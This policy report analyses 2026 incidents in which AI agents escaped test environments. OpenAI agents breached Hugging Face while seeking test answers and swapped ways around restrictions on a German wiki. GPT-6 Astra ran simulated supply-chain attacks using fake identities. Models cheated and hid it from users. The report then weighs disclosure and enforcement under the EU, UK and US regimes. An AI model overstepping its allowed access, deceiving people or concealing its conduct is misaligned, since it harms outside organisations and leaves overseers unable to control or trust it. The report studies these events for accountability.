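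| June 2026 | US government, UK AISI and others | No universal jailbreak found in Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Not applicable | Anthropic, as reported by Quartz |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round | Not given; OpenAI had worked on mitigations by launch | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.6 cheated on tasks and often did not tell the user | No repair described | OpenAI |

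## Who was told, and when, in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Several times in 2026, AI agents entered or misused outside organisations' systems without permission. In most cases, a developer or institute was training or testing the agents, and no customer was using them. The incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of the EU's legal duties and the voluntary arrangements in the UK and US, because each time someone had to notice what the agents were doing and decide whom to tell.

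How soon an event is discovered depends mainly on how closely anyone was watching. After that, the developer or tester determines how soon others are told. Only this second delay counts in judging how early notice was given, but a government that hears of an attack three months late is no better off if the developer also discovered it late.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they had broken out of a closed test environment to look for the answers to the test. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals for the test.

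Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, a week after it began. It also alerted the authorities before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to IAPP, which does not name them. This alert from the victim was the first known notice to a government.

Willison, a programmer and blogger, says OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July, ten days after it began. OpenAI says its security team found the activity internally but gives no date. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and had started to contain the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

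European Commission officials later said that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public. If they meant before OpenAI's own announcement, and Willison's date is right, the Commission heard within two days of the discovery, well inside the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. But if OpenAI had reason to suspect its own agents on 14 July, a first report on 20 July would have been a day late. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office under the AI Act, but doesn't say when.

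There were warning signs more than two months before the attack. In August, OpenAI executives said that during training in May the company had given agents tasks that should have been impossible, and that the agents had left notes for each other on an internal message board. This was evidence of a flaw, but no incident-reporting deadline applied because nobody had been harmed.

The agents had exploited a previously unknown weakness in another company's software, and OpenAI followed the usual practice of disclosing it to that company. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services. OpenAI did not say when it sent these notices, so some owners may have waited nearly three weeks to be told.

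### Anthropic's three breaches

The Hugging Face attack apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. The models were meant to run in closed test environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

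Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest took place about three months or more before the announcement. Probably nobody at Anthropic had noticed the breaches for most of that time. If the review began after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic took at most nine days to find the breaches, brief the Commission and publish. It is unclear when Anthropic told the three organisations.

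This is a rare example of one developer's disclosure leading another to check its own models. Anthropic seems to have acted on public news rather than a government warning.

### What the Commission said on 31 July

On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", as The Indian Express reported. The companies were to supply more information, and the officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

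The statement is literally true of the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI knew about the attack before Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The officials probably meant that OpenAI had told them before it publicly accepted responsibility. They did not say how long before, so it could have been an hour or a week.

**An existing legal duty** may explain the briefings. The reporting duty had applied for almost a year, and both companies had signed the Code. But the officials did not mention receiving formal incident reports, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required any. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the duty because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. However, MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes its test environment. A company unsure whether it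 had to report had good reason to do so anyway.

The prospect of fines is a weaker explanation. Both companies had reason to want good relations with a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine them. But the attack largely determined when OpenAI had to speak, because once Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI would have had to explain itself soon, whenever the fines began. If fines had been the main motive, developers should also have filed formal reports more readily after 2 August, and at least one later case suggests they did not.

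Ordinary cooperation explains the briefings at least as well as the legal duty does. Companies often warn regulators before bad news breaks, and these two had little to lose by doing so because both were about to publish anyway. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, says the companies had disclosed their documents to the AI Office voluntarily.

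The statement is therefore good evidence that the companies cooperated, but it does not show whether they would have done so without a legal duty. Either motive could have led to a briefing in late July. A better test would be an incident that outsiders did not know about and the developer could have kept secret.

The early briefings were also incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office judged the companies' documents insufficient and sent requests for information. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed topics that match those of the late-August requests, so these were probably the same letters. If so, the Office still lacked information it wanted about the Hugging Face attack roughly five weeks after OpenAI first briefed it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) calls the matter an investigation, but by mid-October the Commission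 had not announced any finding of infringement.

### The German wiki

OpenAI could have kept quiet for longer about its agents' use of DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Then, between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used it as a message board. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The agents exchanged answers to test tasks and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI disputed that this was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

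Here too, someone affected noticed early. A moderator began deleting the agents' pages on 2 June, 22 days after the first edits. The agents continued, making about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June.

OpenAI may have discovered the problem on 21 June, when visitors linked to the company looked at the wiki. The posting largely stopped the next day, and the researchers infer that OpenAI had intervened. The Rundown AI cautions in *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* that this sequence does not prove what OpenAI knew. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the episode for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the agents'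 activity.

The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. If OpenAI had known since 21 June, it said nothing publicly for 76 days. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever contacted the people who run the wiki.

The date a government first heard is harder to establish. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that on 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, responded to the news about the wiki by saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He declined to say when it arrived. The Next Web and other outlets took him to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki episode. Regnier's published words fit both accounts, since "an incident report" could have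 been the one about Hugging Face, so OpenAI may never have filed a report on the wiki.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, assumes that OpenAI filed the report and suggests why a company might report an incident below the legal threshold. OpenAI had just said publicly that disclosure needed to improve, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

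If OpenAI sent the AI Office a report on the wiki, the date matters. A prompt report in late June, more than two months before the researchers published their findings, would be strong evidence that the duty works without publicity. A report on 6 September would have come 77 days after OpenAI apparently noticed the problem, and only once the story was in the news. The Commission could settle this by publishing the date.

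After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer their questions. Nolan writes that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents.

The Commission soon took a harder tone. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also mentioned the power to recall models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

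### Incidents that took months to come out

On 12 May RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, stopped accepting new users for four days. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that it also deleted over 500 malicious files. Independent researchers publicly linked the episode to OpenAI's agents on 11 September, 122 days later. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry but said their tasks had been harmless. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

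A week after the researchers published, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal incident report. The Commission's power to impose fines had taken effect more than six weeks earlier. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI was still investigating, so it may have filed a report later.

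On 18 June, OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. Because the portal belongs to the government, this report also notified the victim. Bot Mutiny lists the case in its tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the entry into the portal. It reported within two days if it found out on 8 September, but waited almost three months if it already knew in June. The report came six days after the researchers published their findings on the wiki, so OpenAI may have found the Medicare entry during a wider search of its records, though the timing could also be a coincidence. The AI Act would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because reports under the Act go to authorities in the EU.

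On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions. The researchers relied on traces that the agents had left in public. An agent that entered a private system and posted nothing would be much harder to spot, so more cases may exist.

### UK AISI's own testing incident

UK AISI also lost control of agents it was testing. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the project's maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

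The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. They then spent several days reviewing all 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the actions, learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery. UK AISI published its account the next day, without saying when it told Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was responsible for the other 17.

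UK AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing, and worked with the company to notify the users the agents had contacted. It has also contacted other affected parties, but gives no dates.

A six-day wait is short compared with the wiki case, but it could still matter, because another tester might have given the same models open internet access on 29 July without knowing of the danger. That day, Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI about a separate incident in which a configuration error had let OpenAI's models reach the internet and break into a real website. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* gives 29 July as the date of the incident, but OpenAI says Irregular reported it that day, so the time between the incident and the report is uncertain.

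Reviewing all the runs seems to have produced a fuller report. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in only one of its 35 runs. If that is its true rate, someone who ran it ten times would have about a 75% chance of seeing no misbehavior ((34/35)^10 ≈ 0.75). A warning sent within the hour would have reached OpenAI sooner, but it could not have included how often the model behaved this way.

### Did UK AISI or CAISI hear first?

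The public record does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic told UK AISI or CAISI about their own incidents before they told the Commission, or at all. OpenAI's announcement on the Hugging Face attack cites UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence of what the model can do, but does not mention notifying any government. The announcement also leaves out the briefing that Commission officials later described, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI told no one.

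Both companies had opportunities to tell them. Both had testing agreements with the institutes, and UK AISI was testing their models that month. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers also met White House officials on 4 August to preview the new testing framework. It is not publicly known whether anyone discussed the incidents there, or whether UK AISI informed CAISI or the AI Office about its own incident.

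An early private warning might have made little difference to UK AISI. It began the exercise with open internet access on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The institute later acknowledged it had not reassessed the risks of internet access quickly enough.

### The delays compared

The table lists the incidents in the order in which they began. "Discovery" means discovery by the developer or tester, not by the victim.

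| Incident | Start to discovery | Discovery to government notice | Start to government notice | Start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches (from April) | Unclear | Probably 9 days at most | About three months or more for the earliest | About three months or more for the earliest |
| German wiki (from 11 May) | 41 days, if OpenAI discovered it on 21 June | 78 days at most, if OpenAI reported it at all | 119 days at most, if OpenAI reported it at all | 116 days |
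| RubyGems (from 12 May) | Unclear | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office after 129 days | 122 days until researchers named OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (18 June) | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days | 123 days at most |
| Hugging Face (from 9 July) | 10 days | 2 days at most, from OpenAI to the Commission | 12 days at most; Hugging Face alerted authorities separately | 7 days by Hugging Face, 12 by OpenAI |
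| UK AISI's test (from 25 July) | 3 days at most | None, since UK AISI is a government body | 3 days at most | 10 days |

These figures cannot show which arrangement is faster, because there are only six incidents and most reflect OpenAI's practices. Five involve its models, and it was running the agents in four of those. The choice of case can also reverse the result. OpenAI apparently told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack within two days, while UK AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its test, which makes the EU's arrangement look three times as fast. If the wiki case is used instead of Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported it only on 7 September, the EU's arrangement looks 13 times as slow as UK AISI.

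The events also differ in kind. UK AISI discovered the misbehaviour in its own exercise, so its speed is not evidence of whether developers volunteer information to the institutes. The Commission had to rely on developers to tell it what had happened inside their companies, and in the Medicare case the government was itself the victim.

Many of the most important dates are missing. For three of the six incidents, it is unclear when the developer discovered the problem, and for the wiki, the date is inferred from visits to a website. Almost all the events also took place before 2 August, while the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the table provides little evidence of how developers behave when they face fines.

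The apparent sharp drop in publication delays in July may be misleading. The earlier incidents came to light after the Hugging Face attack prompted people to search for others, and slow cases from later in the year may not have surfaced yet. An incident that began on 1 October would not become public until 25 January 2027 if it took as long as the wiki case.

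## Who checks that a flaw has been fixed?

Usually only the developer checks that a flaw has been fixed. The EU can check a fix and penalise a developer that leaves a flaw unfixed, but there was no public sign by early December 2026 that it had done either. UK AISI and CAISI retest some models but cannot impose penalties.

Holding a developer to account for a fix takes four steps:

1. The developer states what it will do, and by when.
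2. Someone outside the company retests the model.
3. Someone publishes the result.
4. The developer faces a consequence if the fix has failed.

If a developer says it will retrain a filter to block a jailbreak but gives no date, nobody can say that the repair is late. If no outsider repeats the attack, the only evidence that the filter works is the developer's word. Customers can't take account of a failed retest unless someone publishes it, and a developer that risks nothing by waiting may put the repair off.

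| Step | EU AI Office | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer states its fix | Required in incident reports; the Office also asked two developers in November 2026 | No known requirement; some developers describe fixes voluntarily |
| Outsider retests | The Office can demand access; no publicly known evaluation | Has happened several times, with the developer's cooperation |
| Result published | No incident report made public | UK AISI publishes some results; CAISI has stopped |
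| Failure has a consequence | Orders and fines are possible; none publicly known | None that the institutes can impose |

### What has the EU done so far?

After its general requests for information in August, the AI Office wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been that year, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

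This is the first publicly known case of the Office asking developers what they had repaired. The request came 108 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The companies will be describing their own fixes, so their replies will complete only the first step.

For the second step, the Office would have to evaluate a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies in October, but this seems to have meant the requests for information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the first actions are always requests and that investigations are also possible. She probably would not have said this if a formal investigation had already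 begun.

Later in November, Uuk's newsletter reported on an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The Commission could have begun an evaluation confidentially, but it could hardly have kept a model's removal from the market secret.

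The Office is preparing to test models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the 38 extra enforcement posts the Commission has proposed still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Publication is the EU's weakest step. None of the incident reports that developers have sent to the AI Office appears to be public. The Office does share some information in summary, and on 16 November it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society and business representatives, an overview of technological developments that covered incidents. But a customer cannot look up whether OpenAI has fixed a particular flaw.

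Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Office cannot check whether a flaw has been fixed if neither it nor the developer has noticed it.

### Should the EU have punished someone by now?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Counting from 2 August 2026, that period ends between early November and early February 2027. She argued that developers will treat the rules as paperwork if breaking them has no consequences.

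The best argument for taking time over a fine is that a rushed one could do more damage than a late one. The Court of Justice could annul it, and if the Commission lost its first case, other developers would be encouraged to resist. It also has to prove an infringement, and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

Enforcement also carries a political risk. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are also American. The risk of retaliation may explain a delay, but it is a poor reason for leaving a proven infringement unpunished.

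The Commission could also act without fining anyone. Christoph argues that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings, before it had imposed any fines. If AI developers react the same way, the Commission could put a lot of pressure on them by opening a case and publishing an outline of its concerns. A confidential request for information puts much less pressure on a developer, because neither its customers nor its rivals learn what the Office suspects.

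### How far do the institutes get?

The institutes have done best at retesting. In 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards in repeated rounds, which let it check whether each fix held. It also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds in 2026.

But these retests depended on the developer supplying something to test. When OpenAI gave UK AISI a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5, the institute could not verify the final safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. An institute could try an old jailbreak on the released product, but if it failed, the testers might not know whether the flaw had been fixed or an unrelated filter had blocked the attack.

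UK AISI can publish unflattering findings about named models. Its 2026 blog posts include evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, most of which measure what a model can do. None of the post summaries on the blog's list describes a retest of a flaw that a developer said it had fixed. It is unclear whether the unpublished testing agreements prevent such posts or the institute has not written one.

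The Kimi K3 assessment was a joint project with CAISI. It seems to have appeared around 23 July, after press reports that US officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI's British partner can therefore still publish, at least occasionally, results that CAISI no longer publishes itself. The assessment was convenient for Washington because it found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

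UK AISI has been more open about its own fixes. On 1 October, about nine weeks after its agents misbehaved on the open internet, it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to be done. An outsider would still have to test those changes, but developers could publish similar updates on flaws the institutes report to them.

The fourth step is missing. A developer that ignores an institute's report risks bad publicity, lost customers and perhaps a worse relationship with the testers. Other authorities may step in after an incident (Virkkunen said several US states were investigating), but they have less reason to act on a flaw that has so far appeared only in a test.

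Publication can at least help others to protect themselves without waiting for the developer. On 1 December UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

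### GPT-6 Astra: a published flaw with no public retest

UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are a good test of the voluntary arrangement because the institute publicly reported a serious flaw in a named model that was already on sale.

The institute tested Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. It wanted to know whether the model would attack outside targets when told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, as other models had done in that summer's incidents. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

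Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people use. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) describes a typical run. Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes it first sent harmless contributions to win trust, or argued against accurate security reviews.

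UK AISI then told the model more plainly that anything not on the list of targets was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is a large improvement, and customers can give the same instruction, but the flaw remains. At that rate, ten such runs would still have about a 57% chance of producing at least one complete attack (1 − (45/49)^10 ≈ 0.57).

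There are three reasons to be careful with these results:

- Astra may have realised that it was in a simulation and behaved differently for that reason. UK AISI calls this the main limitation, though it thinks the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.
- Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor might simply have said no.
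- The results do not show how often an attack would get past the classifiers in the released product.

The last point also affects what would count as a fix. OpenAI could retrain the model to stay within scope, which a retest with the classifiers off would check. It could instead rely on the classifiers to stop the model, in which case the retest would need them on.

The timing suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem when it released the model. UK AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after the release. But *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, discussed the institute's evaluation on 4 September. Some of the results were therefore public within a day of the release, and OpenAI had almost certainly seen them by then.

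OpenAI may have thought the evidence was favourable overall. Socket also describes a simulation in which reviewers or monitors raised 34 serious flags about Astra's behaviour across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra behaved better than Sol by that measure, but in UK AISI's scenarios it was more than four times as likely to complete an attack. Both results can be right, because UK AISI was deliberately looking for situations like those in the summer's incidents. A developer that could choose which result to publish would obviously prefer the one from the simulation.

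OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the institute's findings. Around the time the report came out, it abandoned the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation or for telling users accurately what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI evidently takes the problem seriously, since it gave up a planned release over a very similar flaw. However, it based the decision on its own tests, and withholding GPT-6.1 did not fix GPT-6.

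By early December, only the third of the four steps had clearly happened, because UK AISI had published its findings. OpenAI had not publicly said how or when it would repair GPT-6 Astra, and no retest was public. The December test of Astra's hacking skills was not a retest, because it measured whether the model could break into a network when told to, not whether it would leave other networks alone.

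Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to a retest, because 20 runs over the same mix of scenarios would be enough to show whether OpenAI had made real progress. If Astra still attacked in 29.2% of runs, the chance of seeing no attacks in 20 runs would be only about 1 in 1,000 (0.708^20). A clean result would not prove that the attacks had stopped, since a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% would also have no attacks in 20 runs about 27% of the time.

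### Should Britain create legal powers?

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. That would go well beyond the prime minister's proposal in November to make developers report incidents. Parliament could give the new powers to UK AISI, or give them to a separate regulator and leave the testing to the institute.

The Astra case is a strong argument for some kind of legal powers. A British authority with such powers could have given OpenAI a deadline for explaining its fix, demanded the repaired version for a retest and fined the company if it refused. UK AISI had no such powers, so it could only publish its report and wait for OpenAI to act.

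The main objection is that the institute might never have discovered the flaw if it had been a regulator. It needed access to the model before release and had to run it without the classifiers. UK AISI says it can disable developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". A developer that expects a fine for whatever testers find may give them only what the law requires, and its engineers may consult a lawyer before answering questions. UK AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview within about a week of its announcement, while the AI Office, which was about to gain enforcement powers, struggled to get access.

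That comparison is weaker than it looks, because UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for longer than the AI Office had. The Office also still lacked its legal powers when it was struggling, so its difficulties are at least as good an argument for those powers as against them. Splitting testing from enforcement would answer part of the objection, since engineers could keep working with testers who cannot fine their company. But the split would do little to reassure a developer if the testers had to pass every finding to the regulator.

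A British law would also have limited reach. Most leading developers are American, and Washington could restrict foreigners' access to their models, as it did in June 2026. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but developers might then release their models there later or not at all. Supporters can answer that the EU has taken the same risk and OpenAI and Anthropic still sell there, but the EU is a much larger market, so Britain would have less bargaining power.

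Developers have supported both approaches. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that ongoing collaborations can go deeper and yield more value than one-off tests before release, and that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust". It credited the depth to continuous work with expert testers, not to the testers' lack of legal powers, so its argument is compatible with a law requiring such work. The claim about accountability is only partly right, because the collaboration let outsiders check OpenAI's fixes, but the company would have faced no consequences for ignoring their reports.

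By September 2026, Reuters was reporting that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. The best argument for such rules is that a developer that delays a release to fix a flaw loses customers to rivals that don't, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Sceptics can reply that OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals and has more influence over the drafting. General support for rules also commits a developer to very little. In the Astra case, a rule requiring only a written safety policy would have changed nothing. A rule with a repair deadline and a compulsory outside retest would have obliged OpenAI to show whether the model still attacked.

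## Does compulsion make companies report more, or say less?

A duty to report, backed by fines, could make developers disclose flaws they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It could also make them look less hard for flaws and word their reports more carefully. Both can happen in the same company, so a regulator might receive more reports but learn less from each.

### Deterrence and candour

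The deterrence argument for compulsion is that fines make it risky to stay silent. Without them, a developer that volunteers bad news risks losing customers and attracting lawsuits, while a rival that keeps quiet risks little unless somebody finds out. Fines also reach companies that would never volunteer anything, whereas UK AISI and CAISI get inside help only from developers that agree to give it.

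One argument against compulsion is that people disclose less when they expect to be punished for what they disclose. A developer can also avoid looking for problems. The EU's reporting deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company that rarely searches its logs will have few deadlines to meet.

A developer can also read the threshold narrowly. If a chatbot's advice puts someone in hospital for a night, the company may decide that the harm was not "serious".

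Finally, compulsion can let lawyers write the report. An engineer might write, "The filter ignores text in Welsh, and we have known since March." After legal review, this could become, "Certain inputs may have affected the performance of a safeguard." Another developer could use the first version to check its own model, but not the second.

### A developer weighs its options

A company that discovers a data breach can notify people and accept the costs, or stay silent, save the money and risk a penalty and a worse scandal later (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017, *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*). An AI developer with a reportable incident faces much the same choice.

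Suppose reporting would cost the developer €12 million in staff time, legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it pays the same €12 million plus a €108 million fine, or €120 million in total.

| Chance that someone finds out | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €6 million | €12 million | Silence |
| 10% | €12 million | €12 million | No difference |
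| 30% | €36 million | €12 million | Reporting |

The break-even chance is the cost of reporting divided by the total cost of being caught, here 12/120, or 10%. Doubling the fine to €216 million lowers it to about 5.3% (12/228), and so does halving the cost of reporting to €6 million (6/114). A government can therefore get the same effect by raising the fine or making reporting cheaper.

The calculation changes if the developer does not yet know whether an incident has happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that one has, and searching its logs to find out would cost €2 million. If there was an incident, outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it.

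If the developer searches and reports what it finds, it expects to pay €2 million for the search and half of €12 million for the report, or €8 million in total. If it doesn't search, there is a 15% chance that an incident has happened and outsiders will discover it. The developer would then pay the usual €12 million and a smaller fine, say €28 million, for being careless rather than deliberately silent. Its expected cost is 15% of €40 million, or €6 million.

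So this developer would report an incident it knew about, but it saves money by not finding out. Finding out would be cheaper only if the fine for carelessness exceeded about €41 million or the chance of discovery exceeded 40%.

Real developers have other reasons to look for flaws, since an undetected flaw can do more damage later and many engineers would refuse to ignore one. But the example shows that fines work well for events that outsiders are likely to discover, such as an attack on another company's servers, and less well for flaws that only the developer's own staff could notice.

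### Aviation: compulsory and voluntary reports, both protected

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would be more open with a body that could not punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned.

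Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA generally waives a fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. By the late 2010s NASA was receiving about 100,000 reports a year.

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authority. Near misses count, because the regulation covers events that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrects the problem. If the employer identifies a risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, the final results within three months.

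The EU also protects people who report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and states generally must not bring proceedings over inadvertent infringements that they learn about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or extreme carelessness, and national criminal law still applies.

Nobody knows how many events go unreported, so the comparison does not show which scheme captures a larger share. NASA's total also doesn't measure how often something happens, because pilots choose what to report. But the EU scheme shows that a legal duty to report doesn't have to rely on punishing people for what they admit.

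Like a pilot, an engineer at an AI company is often the first to see a near miss and may fear the employer's reaction. But anonymity would be harder to provide. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies make leading AI models, so a description of an unusual safeguard could identify the company and perhaps the team. AI developers also have no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is, whereas pilots and regulators share measures such as a deviation of 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

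### Software: publicity speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studies how publishing a vulnerability affects the time a vendor takes to patch it. It uses records from SecurityFocus, a vulnerability website, and the CERT Coordination Center, which by default publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report. Publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

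For example, if a vendor had a 10% chance of patching an unpublished vulnerability each week, it would take seven weeks for the chance of a patch to pass 50%. At 25% a week, it would take three weeks. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities and more slowly to those that CERT had not disclosed.

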